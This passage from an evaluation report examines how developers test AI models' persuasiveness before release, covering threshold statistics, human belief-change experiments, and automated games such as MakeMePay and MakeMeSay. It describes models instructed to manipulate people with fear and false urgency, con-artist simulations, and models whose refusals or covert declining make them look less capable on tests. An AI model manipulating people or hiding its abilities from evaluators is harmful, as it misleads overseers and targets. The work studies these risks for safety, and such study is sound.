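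The upper limit accounts for random variation but not for the systematic effect of noisy ratings. With one rater per text, a model with a true score of 97% would score about 85%, with an upper limit of about 87.5%. The model would pass almost every time, and a larger sample would only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer. The developer needs to correct for reliability, or use enough raters per text, before applying the rule.

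How cautious a developer should be depends on how bad each mistake would be. If a false pass is 20 times as bad as a false hold, a developer should hold a model whenever the chance that it is above the threshold exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. That chance depends on both the test result and how common dangerous models are. Suppose that 2 in 100 models have a true score of 97% and the rest have 90%. The upper-limit rule would hold both dangerous models and four or five harmless ones, so most holds would be unnecessary. This may be acceptable if a hold means another two weeks of testing, but not if it means abandoning the model.

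Some results are too close to the threshold to justify either decision. *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (2026), a study of when to release a small language model's individual outputs, used a predetermined rule with three possible outcomes, based on 95% confidence limits. Under a similar rule for persuasion, developers could release the model if the upper limit is below the threshold, hold it if the lower limit is above the threshold, and otherwise collect more ratings. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* also recommends a larger sample when it is unclear which side of a threshold an effect is on.

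Repeating a test only when the model fails makes false passes more likely. Suppose a model passes if it scores below 95%, and the standard error is 1.5 points. A model with a true score of 96% should fail, but it has a 25% chance of passing. If the developer allows a second attempt after a failure, the chance of passing at least once rises to 44%. If the developer always runs both tests and averages them, the chance falls to 17%. In OpenAI's nuclear tests of o1, reviewers similarly rechecked only the high ratings, so they could correct ratings that were too high but not ones that were too low.

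Testing several versions of a model makes it more likely that one will pass by chance. If a developer tests five versions, each with a true score of 96%, and releases any that scores below 95%, at least one will pass 77% of the time (assuming the errors are independent). *Statistical Software Engineering with Tuned Variables* (2026) lists this kind of selection among the things that automated release checks for AI software need to account for. A developer can guard against it by retesting the chosen version with new raters and texts.

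These rules work only if the developer sets the analysis plan before seeing any scores. The plan should specify the human baseline, the number of raters per text, the treatment of ties, the grounds for excluding a rater, and the conditions for a repeat test. Each of these choices can move a score by several points, so someone who makes them afterwards can often find a reasonable-looking combination that lets the model pass.

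### Should there be a numerical threshold at all?

Some researchers doubt that a number alone should determine whether AI companies release a model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds, which limit what a model can do, from risk thresholds, which limit how likely and severe the resulting harm may be. Other industries routinely use risk thresholds. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

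Koessler and colleagues argue that nobody can yet estimate the risks of AI well enough to base release decisions on a strict risk limit. There have been few incidents to learn from, and companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about who might misuse them. A strict limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds because capability tests are less uncertain than risk estimates.

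A persuasiveness score measures capability, so it avoids some of these objections. But somebody still has to justify a limit of 95% rather than 80% or 99%. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, criticise AI companies for setting thresholds ad hoc, with little justification. They propose deriving limits for misuse from expected harm, which is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and by the harm each success does. They found too little evidence to support any number for biological weapons.

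They did not apply the method to persuasion, where it would probably fail for similar reasons. A developer would have to estimate how many people a campaign would reach, how likely each message is to change what a reader does, and how much harm each change would cause. Ratings don't directly measure any of these. *Dark Speculation* (2025) raises the more basic objection that people can't assign probabilities to some dangers of advanced AI because they haven't yet imagined them.

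The best argument for a numerical threshold is that without one, a company can decide that a result is acceptable after seeing it, whatever it is. Koessler and colleagues likewise note that companies have strong incentives to judge a risk acceptable in hindsight. The EU's code of practice takes a middle course. Developers that sign it must compare risks with tiers that have built-in safety margins, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. In an example framework for the code, METR (2025), a research group that evaluates AI models, adjusts these margins to the level of uncertainty.

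Koessler and colleagues also suggest ways to use a threshold to inform a decision without determining it. Crossing the threshold could oblige a company to run further in-depth tests, or to notify its board or a regulator, which might have the power to veto the release. Further testing suits persuasiveness ratings well because a false alarm would lead to an extra experiment rather than a blocked release. The developer could therefore set the threshold low enough to allow for noisy ratings.

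## Would measuring changes in belief or behaviour give a better criterion?

If a high rating triggers a further test, the natural choice is a belief-change experiment, a randomised study that measures people's views or behaviour after reading a message or having a conversation. It measures actual persuasion, which raters can only try to predict. Since 2024, developers and academics have run several with thousands of participants, so there is now good evidence on how they would work as a release test.

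### How the experiments work

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran a simple early study of belief change, *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024). Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words for it, and rated their support again. An argument's score was the average change among its three readers. The 56 claims concerned issues on which few people have fixed opinions, such as whether governments should regulate emotional AI companions. Human participants competing for a bonus wrote some of the arguments, and Claude models wrote the rest. In all, 3,832 people took part.

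Newer models changed people's views more than older ones of the same class. The best, Claude 3 Opus, did about as well as the human writers, with no statistically significant difference. The most effective prompt overall allowed the models to invent facts and sources.

Support may rise for reasons other than the argument. People may answer differently the second time out of carelessness, or because they can see what the researchers hope for. As a check, Anthropic showed people arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and their answers hardly changed. This is good evidence against carelessness but weaker evidence against the wish to please, because a participant who would move from 4 to 5 on content moderation to please the researchers may still refuse to deny that water freezes at 0°C.

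Anthropic acknowledged that some participants might have exaggerated their change of view to meet expectations, and that others might have stayed close to their first answer. The human writers were not experts in persuasion, each reader saw only one text, and nobody measured whether the effects lasted or changed what people did.

A control group solves part of the problem. Researchers randomly assign people either to the persuasive message or to something else, so that the groups are alike on average at the start. The effect is then:

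effect = average final view of the persuaded group − average final view of the control group

If the group that receives the persuasive message ends at 62 out of 100 and the control group at 53, the effect is 9 points. If both groups started at 50, the first group's 12-point rise would overstate the effect, because the control group rose by 3 points without any persuasion. Measuring people's initial views is still useful, because adjusting for them makes the estimate more precise. A follow-up survey weeks or months later shows how much of the effect remains.

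### Manipulative tactics and their effects

Google DeepMind, whose safety framework has a level for harmful manipulation, has already used belief-change experiments around the release of Gemini 3 Pro. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) describe the tests in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. Some of the results had appeared earlier in the model's official documentation.

The nine experiments covered public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India, with 10,101 participants. Everyone gave an opinion from 0 to 100, for example on whether police should use live facial recognition. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The others talked for at least five turns to Gemini, which had a hidden aim. For half of them, its instructions were to pursue that aim using particular manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear and false urgency. For the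 other half, its instructions did not call for manipulation and ruled out deception and invented facts.

Participants then gave their opinion again and faced choices that seemed to have real consequences. Depending on the subject, they could sign a petition, give part of a bonus of about $3 to a campaign group, stake a smaller bonus on an investment, or exchange bonus money for a trial of a food supplement. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end. But when participants decided, they thought they were giving up money, so their choices are better evidence of persuasion than a number on a scale.

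Gemini was most effective in finance, where it changed more opinions than the cards did and led more people to stake their bonus. On public policy it changed more opinions and won more petition signatures, but not significantly more donations. In health it had no significant effect on behaviour. Without instructions to manipulate, it was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing opinions about the supplements.

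The cards that the control group read were persuasive, particularly in health, where they appeared as reviews from a focus group. A poor result against them therefore doesn't mean that Gemini had no influence. The comparison measures how much more a conversation with Gemini does than written arguments. Measuring the total effect of talking to Gemini would require a control group that reads nothing relevant. A developer can make a model look less dangerous by choosing a persuasive control, much as it can lower a model's ratings by comparing it with better human writers.

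The researchers also used a language model to look for eight manipulative tactics in Gemini's replies on public policy. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was not. Yet the two versions were about equally effective on this topic. People moved less towards Gemini's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it disparaged other groups. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to fear and guilt when people were already resisting.

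Counting manipulative replies is therefore a poor substitute for measuring their effect. Akbulut and colleagues recommend that developers do both, because they regard manipulation as harmful even when it fails. They also found that people in India responded differently from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a reassuring result in one country is weak evidence about another.

### Models against experts and advertisements

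Several academic studies have measured the total effect of a conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue for 707 political positions with 76,977 British adults, in the study mentioned earlier and since published in *Science*. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after conversations averaging nine minutes. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok-3 by 9.1.

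An August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by only 8.6 points. In a direct comparison, the newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, probably because of differences in later training rather than size. The researchers estimate that even a hundredfold increase in the computing power used for a model's initial training would add only 3.2 points. A developer that tested a model's persuasiveness only at its first release could miss a large change in a later update.

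Testing single texts also understates how persuasive a model can be. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 6.9 points, and a conversation with it moved opinion by 3.6 points more than that. ChangeMyView and OpenAI's side-by-side test used only single texts, so even perfect ratings would not have measured this difference.

A later study comes closest to the comparison OpenAI wanted when it judged whether o1 could outperform top human writers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, paid people to talk by text to either a model or a human persuader, without telling them which. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition.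 The debaters helped choose the topics, researched them in advance and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Change in attitude compared with the control group, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 |

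The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The coaching did not significantly improve their results. Of the 275 people in the first two experiments, none had an estimated effect as large as the models' average.

The models included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok that companies had already released. A rule against releasing models that out-persuade human experts would probably have blocked them if developers had applied it to this test. The models replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. But when the researchers held the models to human speed and length, the models did no better than the coached debaters. A threshold based on human performance must specify whether speed counts. Speed should count if the worry is about automated conversations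 with voters, because a propagandist has no reason to slow the model down.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, used campaign advertisements as their human baseline. In two experiments with 19,145 people, they measured how much models changed the percentage who supported a policy. On university fees for illegal immigrants, four models raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points relative to an unrelated video. A campaign video of up to a minute raised it by 13.5 points. These figures can't be compared directly with the points on a 0-to-100 scale above, because someone who moves only from neutral to mild support counts as much as someone who moves from opposition to strong support.

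The comparison with advertising is also unequal, since the median conversation had seven turns and included more than 600 words from the model. It shows that conversations persuade a larger share of the people they reach than advertisements do. A campaign could still gain more from an advertisement if far more people would watch it.

The second experiment by Chen and colleagues shows how precisely such a test can rank models. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted opinion by 16.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 14.5, Gemini 3 by 13.6 and Grok 4 by 10.7, each with a standard error of 1.4. The difference between Claude and Grok is too large to be plausibly due to chance, but Claude and GPT-5 may be equally persuasive.

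The instructions given to a model can matter more than the choice of model. Averaged over both policies, GPT-5 shifted opinion by 20.4 percentage points when told simply to persuade and by 11.0 when told to rely on information. The information prompt had been the most effective in the *Science* study, and it seemed to help Claude. A developer that tested GPT-5 only with that prompt would have recorded about half the effect produced by the simple instruction to persuade.

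### How long the effects last

In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from the expert comparison, five to ten months after their conversations. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Chen and colleagues measured opinions only immediately after the conversation.

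A developer would have to decide how long an effect must last to count towards its threshold. A fraudster needs a victim to believe something for an hour, a campaign may need a voter to believe it for a day, and a movement that wants lasting converts needs much longer. A developer is likely to know only the immediate effect before release, because few companies would hold back a finished model for months to wait for a follow-up survey. The developer could still run the survey after release and use the result to adjust the threshold for the next model.

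### Beliefs and actions

A test of beliefs may also rank models or prompts wrongly if the danger lies in what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear war and pig welfare. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address on a separate website. Talking to a model raised the proportion who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

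The conditions that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Giving people information about the issue changed attitudes more than any other strategy but raised the signature rate the least, by 16.2 percentage points. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies raised it the most, by 23.7 points.

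This seems to conflict with the 317 studies discussed earlier, in which measuring attitudes and measuring behaviour led to similar conclusions about which version of a message worked better. But the new correlations are quite uncertain because they rest on so few conditions. With 15 conditions, a measured correlation of 0.05 is consistent with a true one anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. Errors in estimating each condition's effect also pull the correlation towards zero.

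However, Hackenburg and colleagues offer a plausible explanation of why effects on attitudes and behaviour might really differ. The models changed attitudes mostly among people who did not already support a petition, while the signatures they won came mostly from existing supporters. An extremist group might likewise use a model to get sympathisers to act, and a test that measured only beliefs could miss almost all of that effect.

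Donations give similar evidence of influence over behaviour. In the last experiment of the expert comparison, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral conversation. Talking to canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity increased it by 7 pence. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the conversation with Claude nor the one with a canvasser had a detectable effect on what they gave.

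### What participants guess, and what nobody can test

Most of these results still depend on what people report about their own views. A person who has just spent ten minutes hearing a chatbot argue for higher taxes can probably guess why the next question is about taxes, while someone in a control group who talked about something else has no such clue. Random assignment doesn't remove this difference, so some of the measured effect could come from people reporting agreement to be polite.

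Hackenburg and colleagues argue that inattention or a wish to please can't easily explain an effect still present months later. This is a good reason to think the remaining 1.9 points were real, but it can't show how much of the original 12.9 was. Donations and petition signatures are stronger evidence because people are less likely to give money or sign their names just to be polite. Comparing two persuaders is also safer than comparing one with a neutral control, since participants in both persuasion groups can guess the aim about equally well. Politeness would therefore distort a threshold based on total effect more than one based on a model's lead over human experts.

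The experiments also pay people for their attention. Outside a study, many people would close the chat after the first reply, so a measured effect can exaggerate a model's influence on the public. It can also understate the danger to someone who talks to the same chatbot every evening for months, because none of these studies tested such prolonged use.

Researchers can't ethically test the worst outcomes. They can't defraud pensioners, and Anthropic considered experiments with real disinformation campaigns unacceptably dangerous. They have to infer the risk of serious harm from small and mostly harmless acts. A model that gets people to give 21 pence more to a children's charity may or may not be able to persuade them to hand over their savings, which they would protect much more carefully.

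The experiments can create a hazard themselves, because conversations labelled with their effects could be used to train more persuasive models. This is partly why the UK AI Security Institute, which took part in several of the experiments, does not allow researchers to share most transcripts. The concern is realistic, since researchers in the *Science* study used such data to train a model that picks the most persuasive of several possible replies. With its help, a small Llama model that anyone can download moved opinion by about 9 points instead of 6, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

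### What an experiment costs

The number of people needed depends mainly on how small a difference the developer wants to detect. For two groups of equal size, the standard formula is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ difference²

SD is the standard deviation of people's answers. The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. With an SD of 25 on a 100-point scale, detecting a 2-point difference takes 2 × 7.84 × 625 ÷ 4 = 2,450 people per group.

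| Difference to detect | People per group | People per group after adjusting for initial views |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 9,800 | 3,500 |
| 2 points | 2,450 | 880 |
| 4 points | 610 | 220 |
| 8 points | 150 | 55 |

The last column is based on an assumed correlation of 0.8 between people's initial and final views. The adjustment then removes 64% of the variation (0.8 squared), so the developer needs 36% as many people.

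A large AI company could afford even the unadjusted figure. Participants in the petition and expert studies earned about £12 an hour. At that rate, a 20-minute session costs £4 per person, and two groups of 2,450 people cost about £20,000, plus the recruitment platform's fees. The study wouldn't take long either, as Hackenburg and colleagues collected responses from 8,000 people in six days for their first petition experiment.

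The cost rises quickly when a developer has many things to test. To test ten versions of a model with four prompts each, and detect 2-point differences from a control group, a developer would need about 100,000 people and £400,000. That is more people than took part in the *Science* study, and the test would cover only one subject in one country. A comparison with experts costs even more, because they have to be available for live conversations, and the canvassers earned £140 an hour.

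### Ratings as a first screen

A developer could reduce this cost by having people rate all 40 combinations of version and prompt, then running an experiment on the most promising few. The ratings needn't be very accurate, because testing the third most persuasive combination instead of the first will probably still give a fair idea of what the model can do.

It would be riskier to use ratings to excuse a model from the experiment altogether, because nobody would then discover the mistake. Suppose the most persuasive 10% of models are dangerous, and a developer runs experiments only on models with above-average ratings. The share of dangerous models it would miss depends on how strongly the ratings correlate with actual effects. If both follow a bell curve, the results are:

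| Correlation between models' ratings and effects | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 16% |
| 0.8 | 2% |

The petition study gives the most encouraging evidence that ratings could work as a screen. After their conversations, participants rated how much they had learned on a scale from 0 to 100. The average rating correlated with the effect on attitudes at 0.87 across the 15 conditions in the first experiment, and at 0.85 across the eight strategies in the second. O'Keefe's objection to correlations across individual people doesn't apply here, because these correlations are across randomly assigned conditions.

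The same answers correlated at −0.15 and −0.16 with the effect on signatures. On this evidence, a screen based on learning could find the prompts that change beliefs but not those that lead to action.

The good result also may not carry over to the ratings that developers have used. The participants had held the conversations themselves, whereas OpenAI's evaluators graded replies meant for somebody else. The participants also reported how much they had learned rather than how persuasive the text was. Some prompts told the models to provide information, which would raise both learning and attitude change, so the correlation might be much weaker among models given the same prompt, which is the comparison a release decision requires.

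Having participants rate their own conversations would save money only if the ratings differed more clearly between models than attitudes do. The expert comparison suggests they might. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the models to human speed, ratings of the strength of the models' arguments fell by 11.8 points out of 100, while the models' effect on attitudes fell by 4.2 points. If both measures have a standard deviation of 25, detecting the change in ratings takes about 70 people per group, and detecting the change in attitudes takes about 560. Adjusting for initial views would reduce the 560 to about 200, so a study using ratings would need roughly a third as many people. Having outsiders grade short excerpts would be cheaper still, but nobody has shown that their grades track the effects of whole conversations.

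To find out, researchers would need models whose effects had already been measured in experiments. New raters would grade the models' texts without knowing the results, and the researchers would compare each model's average rating with its measured effect. They could start with the arguments Anthropic has published along with the changes in opinion they produced, but these come from only five models, all from 2024 or earlier. The 19 models in the *Science* study would be a better test, though still a small one. If the correlation across those 19 models were 0.8, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.54 to 0.92. At 0.54, the screen in the example above would miss about 14% of dangerous models.

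Such a test should include several strong models of similar ability, because a test that can separate GPT-4o from a very small model may fail to separate two of the latest ones. It should also measure some behaviour, such as donations or signatures. Researchers would have to repeat it as models change, since what makes a model persuasive may change too. In the *Science* study, models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims. Chen and colleagues found that how far a participant's view moved was almost unrelated to the conversation's use of evidence and numbers, but strongly related to suggestions that the person do something, such as call their state representative. Raters who had learned to look for well-evidenced arguments could have given a low score to a conversation that made such suggestions but used little evidence.

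## Can language models replace human raters of persuasion?

By the time it released GPT-4.5, OpenAI was testing persuasion without human participants. Automated tests are cheap and fast, and they can include situations, such as fraud, that would be unethical to try on people. How well a language model can replace people depends partly on which role it takes over.

A model judge does the same task as a human rater. It reads one or two texts with instructions or a rubric, and returns a score or a choice.

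A trained scorer is a model, often a small one, that has learned to predict human ratings from many examples. Dementaviciute and colleagues used one trained on Persuasive-Pairs, the collection of side-by-side judgements described earlier, to measure how well fifteen models could rewrite texts to be more persuasive. A trained scorer's ratings don't drift, as human ratings can when raters tire or grow stricter. But it reproduces the preferences of the people whose ratings it learned from. The scorer in this study was trained on texts written in 2024 or earlier, so it may misjudge a newer model that writes in a different style.

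In simulated persuasion, a language model plays the person whom the tested model tries to persuade. The test measures whether this simulated person does what the tested model was aiming for, such as stating a new opinion or handing over money. Model judges and trained scorers can at best reproduce perceived persuasiveness. Simulated persuasion looks more like a belief-change experiment, but no human's beliefs change in it.

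### MakeMePay and MakeMeSay

OpenAI's two persuasion games are the best-known examples of simulated persuasion. In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and another plays the victim. OpenAI used GPT-4o as the victim and told it that it had just received $100 and should use the money rationally. OpenAI ran 1,000 conversations for each comparison and reported how often the victim paid and what share of the available money the con artist collected.

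The model that gets payments most often may not collect the most money. OpenAI found that GPT-4.5 got a payment most often, in 57% of conversations, but deep research, tested without web browsing, collected the largest share of the money, at 21%. GPT-4.5 had developed a strategy of asking for only $2 or $3. Safety training also affected the two measures differently for o1. The released version got payments in 27% of conversations, compared with 24% for the version without safeguards, but collected 4% of the money instead of 5%, or about $15 per payment instead of $21.

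In MakeMeSay, a model has to get another model to say a codeword, such as "crate", without raising its suspicion. It wins only if the other model says the codeword first and then can't guess it after being told about the game. GPT-4.5 won 72% of its games. Deep research won 24%, less than GPT-4o, although it had collected the most money in MakeMePay. OpenAI valued MakeMeSay partly because playing the game doesn't break any of OpenAI's rules, so its models had no reason to refuse.

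Other developers have adopted MakeMeSay. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports a win rate of 13% for Grok 4 and 0% for Grok 4.1 Thinking, and concludes that advanced persuasion is not a risk with the new model. These figures aren't comparable with OpenAI's, because xAI used a version of Grok-3-Mini as the target instead of GPT-4o, and a more suspicious target lowers every persuader's win rate. A low score is also weak evidence that a model can't persuade people, since Grok 4 scored only 13% but clearly moved human opinion in the minimum-wage experiment described in the previous section.

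### Agreement with a majority and with individuals

Bamberger and colleagues compared GPT-5-mini's choices with those of the 288 Americans in their survey about single-use plastics. The model picked the argument that most people preferred in 72.0% of pairs, while two people who saw the same pair agreed only 56.0% of the time. These percentages measure different things, so they don't show that the model judges persuasiveness better than people do.

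Suppose that 65 out of 100 people prefer argument A to argument B, which was about the average split in the survey. Even a judge that picks A, the majority's favourite, would agree with a randomly chosen person only 65% of the time. Two random people agree less often than that, because either of them may be in the minority. The chance that they both choose A or both choose B is 0.65² + 0.35², or about 55%.

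| Comparison, if every pair split 65 to 35 | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two people | 55% |
| One person and the majority | 65% |
| GPT-5-mini and the majority (as measured) | 72% |
| GPT-5-mini and one person | 57% |

By this estimate, the model matched the majority somewhat better than a single person did, and matched an individual about as well as another person did. Even its lead is uncertain, because the survey used only 50 pairs and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 83%.

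Bamberger and colleagues also left out one participant at a time and compared that person with the model. In 84.1% of cases, the model matched the remaining participants at least as well as the left-out participant did. Ties count toward that figure, so if the comparison works pair by pair, a judge choosing at random would score about 68%, tying with the left-out participant on half the pairs and beating them on another 17.5%.

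A developer that wants only an average score needs a judge that matches the majority. But a judge that gives one answer per pair can't reveal a group that reacts differently from everyone else, such as the pensioners in the earlier example.

Dementaviciute and colleagues compared GPT-4o's judgments with 211 human judgments of which of two passages made the more persuasive case for the same argument. GPT-4o agreed with 77% of them, for a kappa of 0.62. GPT-4 Turbo, which the original study used as its judge, reached a kappa of only 0.46. GPT-5-mini's 72% agreement in the plastics survey corresponds to a kappa of about 0.44, assuming that a guess would match the majority half the time. Good agreement by one judge on one task therefore doesn't guarantee good agreement by another judge or on another task.

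### Predicting real changes of mind

Those two studies compared model judges with people's opinions of texts. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* set a harder test, using the deltas that posters on ChangeMyView award to replies that change their view. It paired each of 3,016 replies that earned a delta with a reply to the same post that didn't, and asked eight models whether each reply would change the poster's view. Kappa ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. The models were right 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

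A delta records one person's reaction, so a human stranger might not have predicted it much better than the models did. But the models' errors were systematic. The models agreed with one another considerably more than with the posters, so a panel of models would share many of the same mistakes. Posters were more likely to reward replies that brought in new material, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the post's vocabulary. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals.

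*Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result. The model DeepSeek-v3.2 scored how far conversations on the forum had influenced the poster, and a random successful conversation outscored a random unsuccessful one 96.0% of the time. However, the conversations apparently included the poster's final message, where posters who have changed their minds often say so. When the researchers replaced that message with one written by a simulated poster, the figure fell to 66.9%, or to 60.5% if the simulated poster had no personal profile to follow. The model could detect persuasion after it had happened, which is much easier than predicting it from the argument.

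### Changes that shouldn't affect the score

A good judge should give an argument about the same score whatever its layout or exact wording. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judge Reliability Harness*, using argumentative essays by American school pupils. Four models graded edited versions of the essays from 1 to 6, and the researchers counted how often the grade matched the expected one.

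| Version of the essay | Average share of matching grades |
|---|---|
| Exact copy | 37.5% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% |
| Longer version | 42.5% |
| Shorter version | 47.5% |
| Three changes of layout | 35.0%, 40.0% and 52.5% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes disrupt judges more than wording changes do. But the judges were almost as inconsistent on exact copies as on the worst layout change, which means much of the inconsistency did not come from the edits.

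Correlations between the grades and the expected grades are stronger evidence that edits affect grading. They ranged from 0.75 to 0.94 for exact copies, but from 0.60 to 0.71 for one of the layout changes. For paraphrases, the correlation was 0.96 for GPT-4o and between 0.33 and 0.54 for the other three judges. Each test used only ten essays, so these figures are rough, and the grades were for writing quality rather than persuasiveness. Still, after one layout change, Claude Sonnet 4.5's grades were wrong by an average of 1.7 points, which would make a fixed threshold of 4 out of 6 almost meaningless.

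### Simulated people

Pohl and colleagues tested whether models can imitate how people change their minds. Six models simulated each of the study's 391 British participants, using the person's profile, initial view and the three comments they had read. For five of the six models, the errors were not significantly biased in either direction. But the average error for an individual was between 0.64 and 0.90 points on a 5-point scale. Simulated participants changed their views more often than the real ones but by smaller amounts, and usually ended up closer to neutral.

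A release test mainly measures a model's average effect, so individual errors that cancel out need not invalidate it. The bigger problem is that the averages were accurate only when the researchers supplied people's real initial views. When the models had to predict those views from traits such as age and personality, all six also got the final views wrong. A developer would therefore still have to survey real people before simulating them.

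The simulations were also poor at identifying which comments people found convincing. The average correlation between a person's ranking and the simulated one was between −0.04 and 0.02. The participants disagreed too much for any single ranking to match them all well, but a model that had picked up even their weak shared preferences should have had an average correlation above zero.

Simulations can be improved. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) scores how closely a simulated person's beliefs follow human patterns over a conversation. Language models with ordinary instructions scored 64, compared with 80 for a human reference. A version that explicitly recorded its beliefs as probabilities and updated them after each message scored 81. A developer would still need to know whether such a simulation ranks persuaders in the same order as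 people do, and there is little evidence on this. Han and colleagues had five people hold 50 conversations with a model, then repeated the conversations with simulated versions of those people. The persuasive effect scores from the real and simulated conversations had a correlation of 0.45.

### Nine tests that disagree

A developer could choose the cheapest automated test if all of them measured the same ability. Dementaviciute and colleagues examined whether they do in October 2026, in the comparison of nine published tests mentioned at the beginning. The comparison covered fifteen models, from the small Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude-Fable-5.1. Where tests needed a simulated person or a judge, GPT-4.1-mini was always the person and GPT-4o the judge.

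| Test | The model's task | Source of the score | Split-half reliability | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Win support for a claim about society or politics | Simulated person's stated support | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Justify choosing one argument over another | Model judge | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Persuade someone to eat less meat | Simulated person's stated intentions | 0.82 | 0.63 |
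| Rewrite Text | Make a human text more persuasive | Trained scorer | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| MakeMeSay | Get someone to say a codeword | Games won | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| Benign Request | Win agreement to a harmless request | Model judge | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| MakeMePay | Get someone to hand over money | Dollars given | 0.97 | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Write a paragraph supporting a falsehood | Simulated reader's answer | 0.98 | −0.57 |
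| Mislead Debate | Argue for a wrong answer | Other debaters' answers | 0.74 | Not calculated |

Mislead Debate did not meet the researchers' standard for reliability. Among the other eight tests, the average correlation between two rankings was 0.25, and no pair exceeded 0.73. The average was higher for the ten smaller models (0.35), mainly because most tests ranked the weakest ones near the bottom. For the five frontier models, where a release decision matters most, the average was 0.00, so one test's ranking of them did not predict another's.

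Random error can't explain the disagreement. If two tests with a reliability of 0.97 measured the same thing, their rankings would correlate at about 0.97. Even for the least reliable pair of the eight, the correlation would be at least 0.86. Correcting for random error raises the average correlation only from 0.25 to 0.29, so each test is consistent, but they measure largely different things.

The five tests that called for honest persuasion agreed with each other more than the three reliable tests of manipulation (MakeMePay, MakeMeSay and False Claim) did, with average correlations of 0.56 and 0.03 respectively. This pattern is only suggestive, because the researchers tried eighteen ways of grouping the eight tests, and none was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of groupings.

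Some of the agreement may also have little to do with persuasion. The last column of the table compares each ranking with the models' results on standard tests of knowledge and of following instructions. The Subjective Opinion ranking matched those results more closely than it matched the ranking from any other persuasion test, so a developer could have got nearly the same ranking without testing persuasion.

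### Ability and willingness

Refusals explain part of the disagreement among the tests. Dementaviciute and colleagues scored a refused attempt as zero, the same as an attempt that persuaded nobody. Claude-Fable-5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay and nearly every conversation in MakeMePay. The model ranked in the top two on four of the five tests of honest persuasion and in the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation. A developer that ran only the manipulation tests could have concluded that it was one of the least persuasive models. Leaving refusals out raised the average correlation among the eight tests from 0.25 to 0.34.

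Models can also decline less openly, as GPT-5.6-Sol did when it corrected false claims it was supposed to defend. In the False Claim test, individual models declined, openly or not, in 12% to 84% of their paragraphs. Models that declined more often scored lower (a correlation of −0.81), so the ranking largely reflected willingness to argue for false claims. When the researchers counted only paragraphs that supported the false claim, the order changed completely, and the test's average correlation with the other tests rose from −0.26 to 0.38.

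The second ranking also reflects more than ability. A model that declines most requests may argue only for the more plausible falsehoods, which would make it look more persuasive than it is.

A score that counts refusals as failures is useful for showing what an ordinary user would get from the released model, while one that excludes them is useful for showing something closer to what a person could get by bypassing the refusals. The same choice arises in tests with human raters, as it did when o1 refused political tasks.

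### Using automated tests in a release decision

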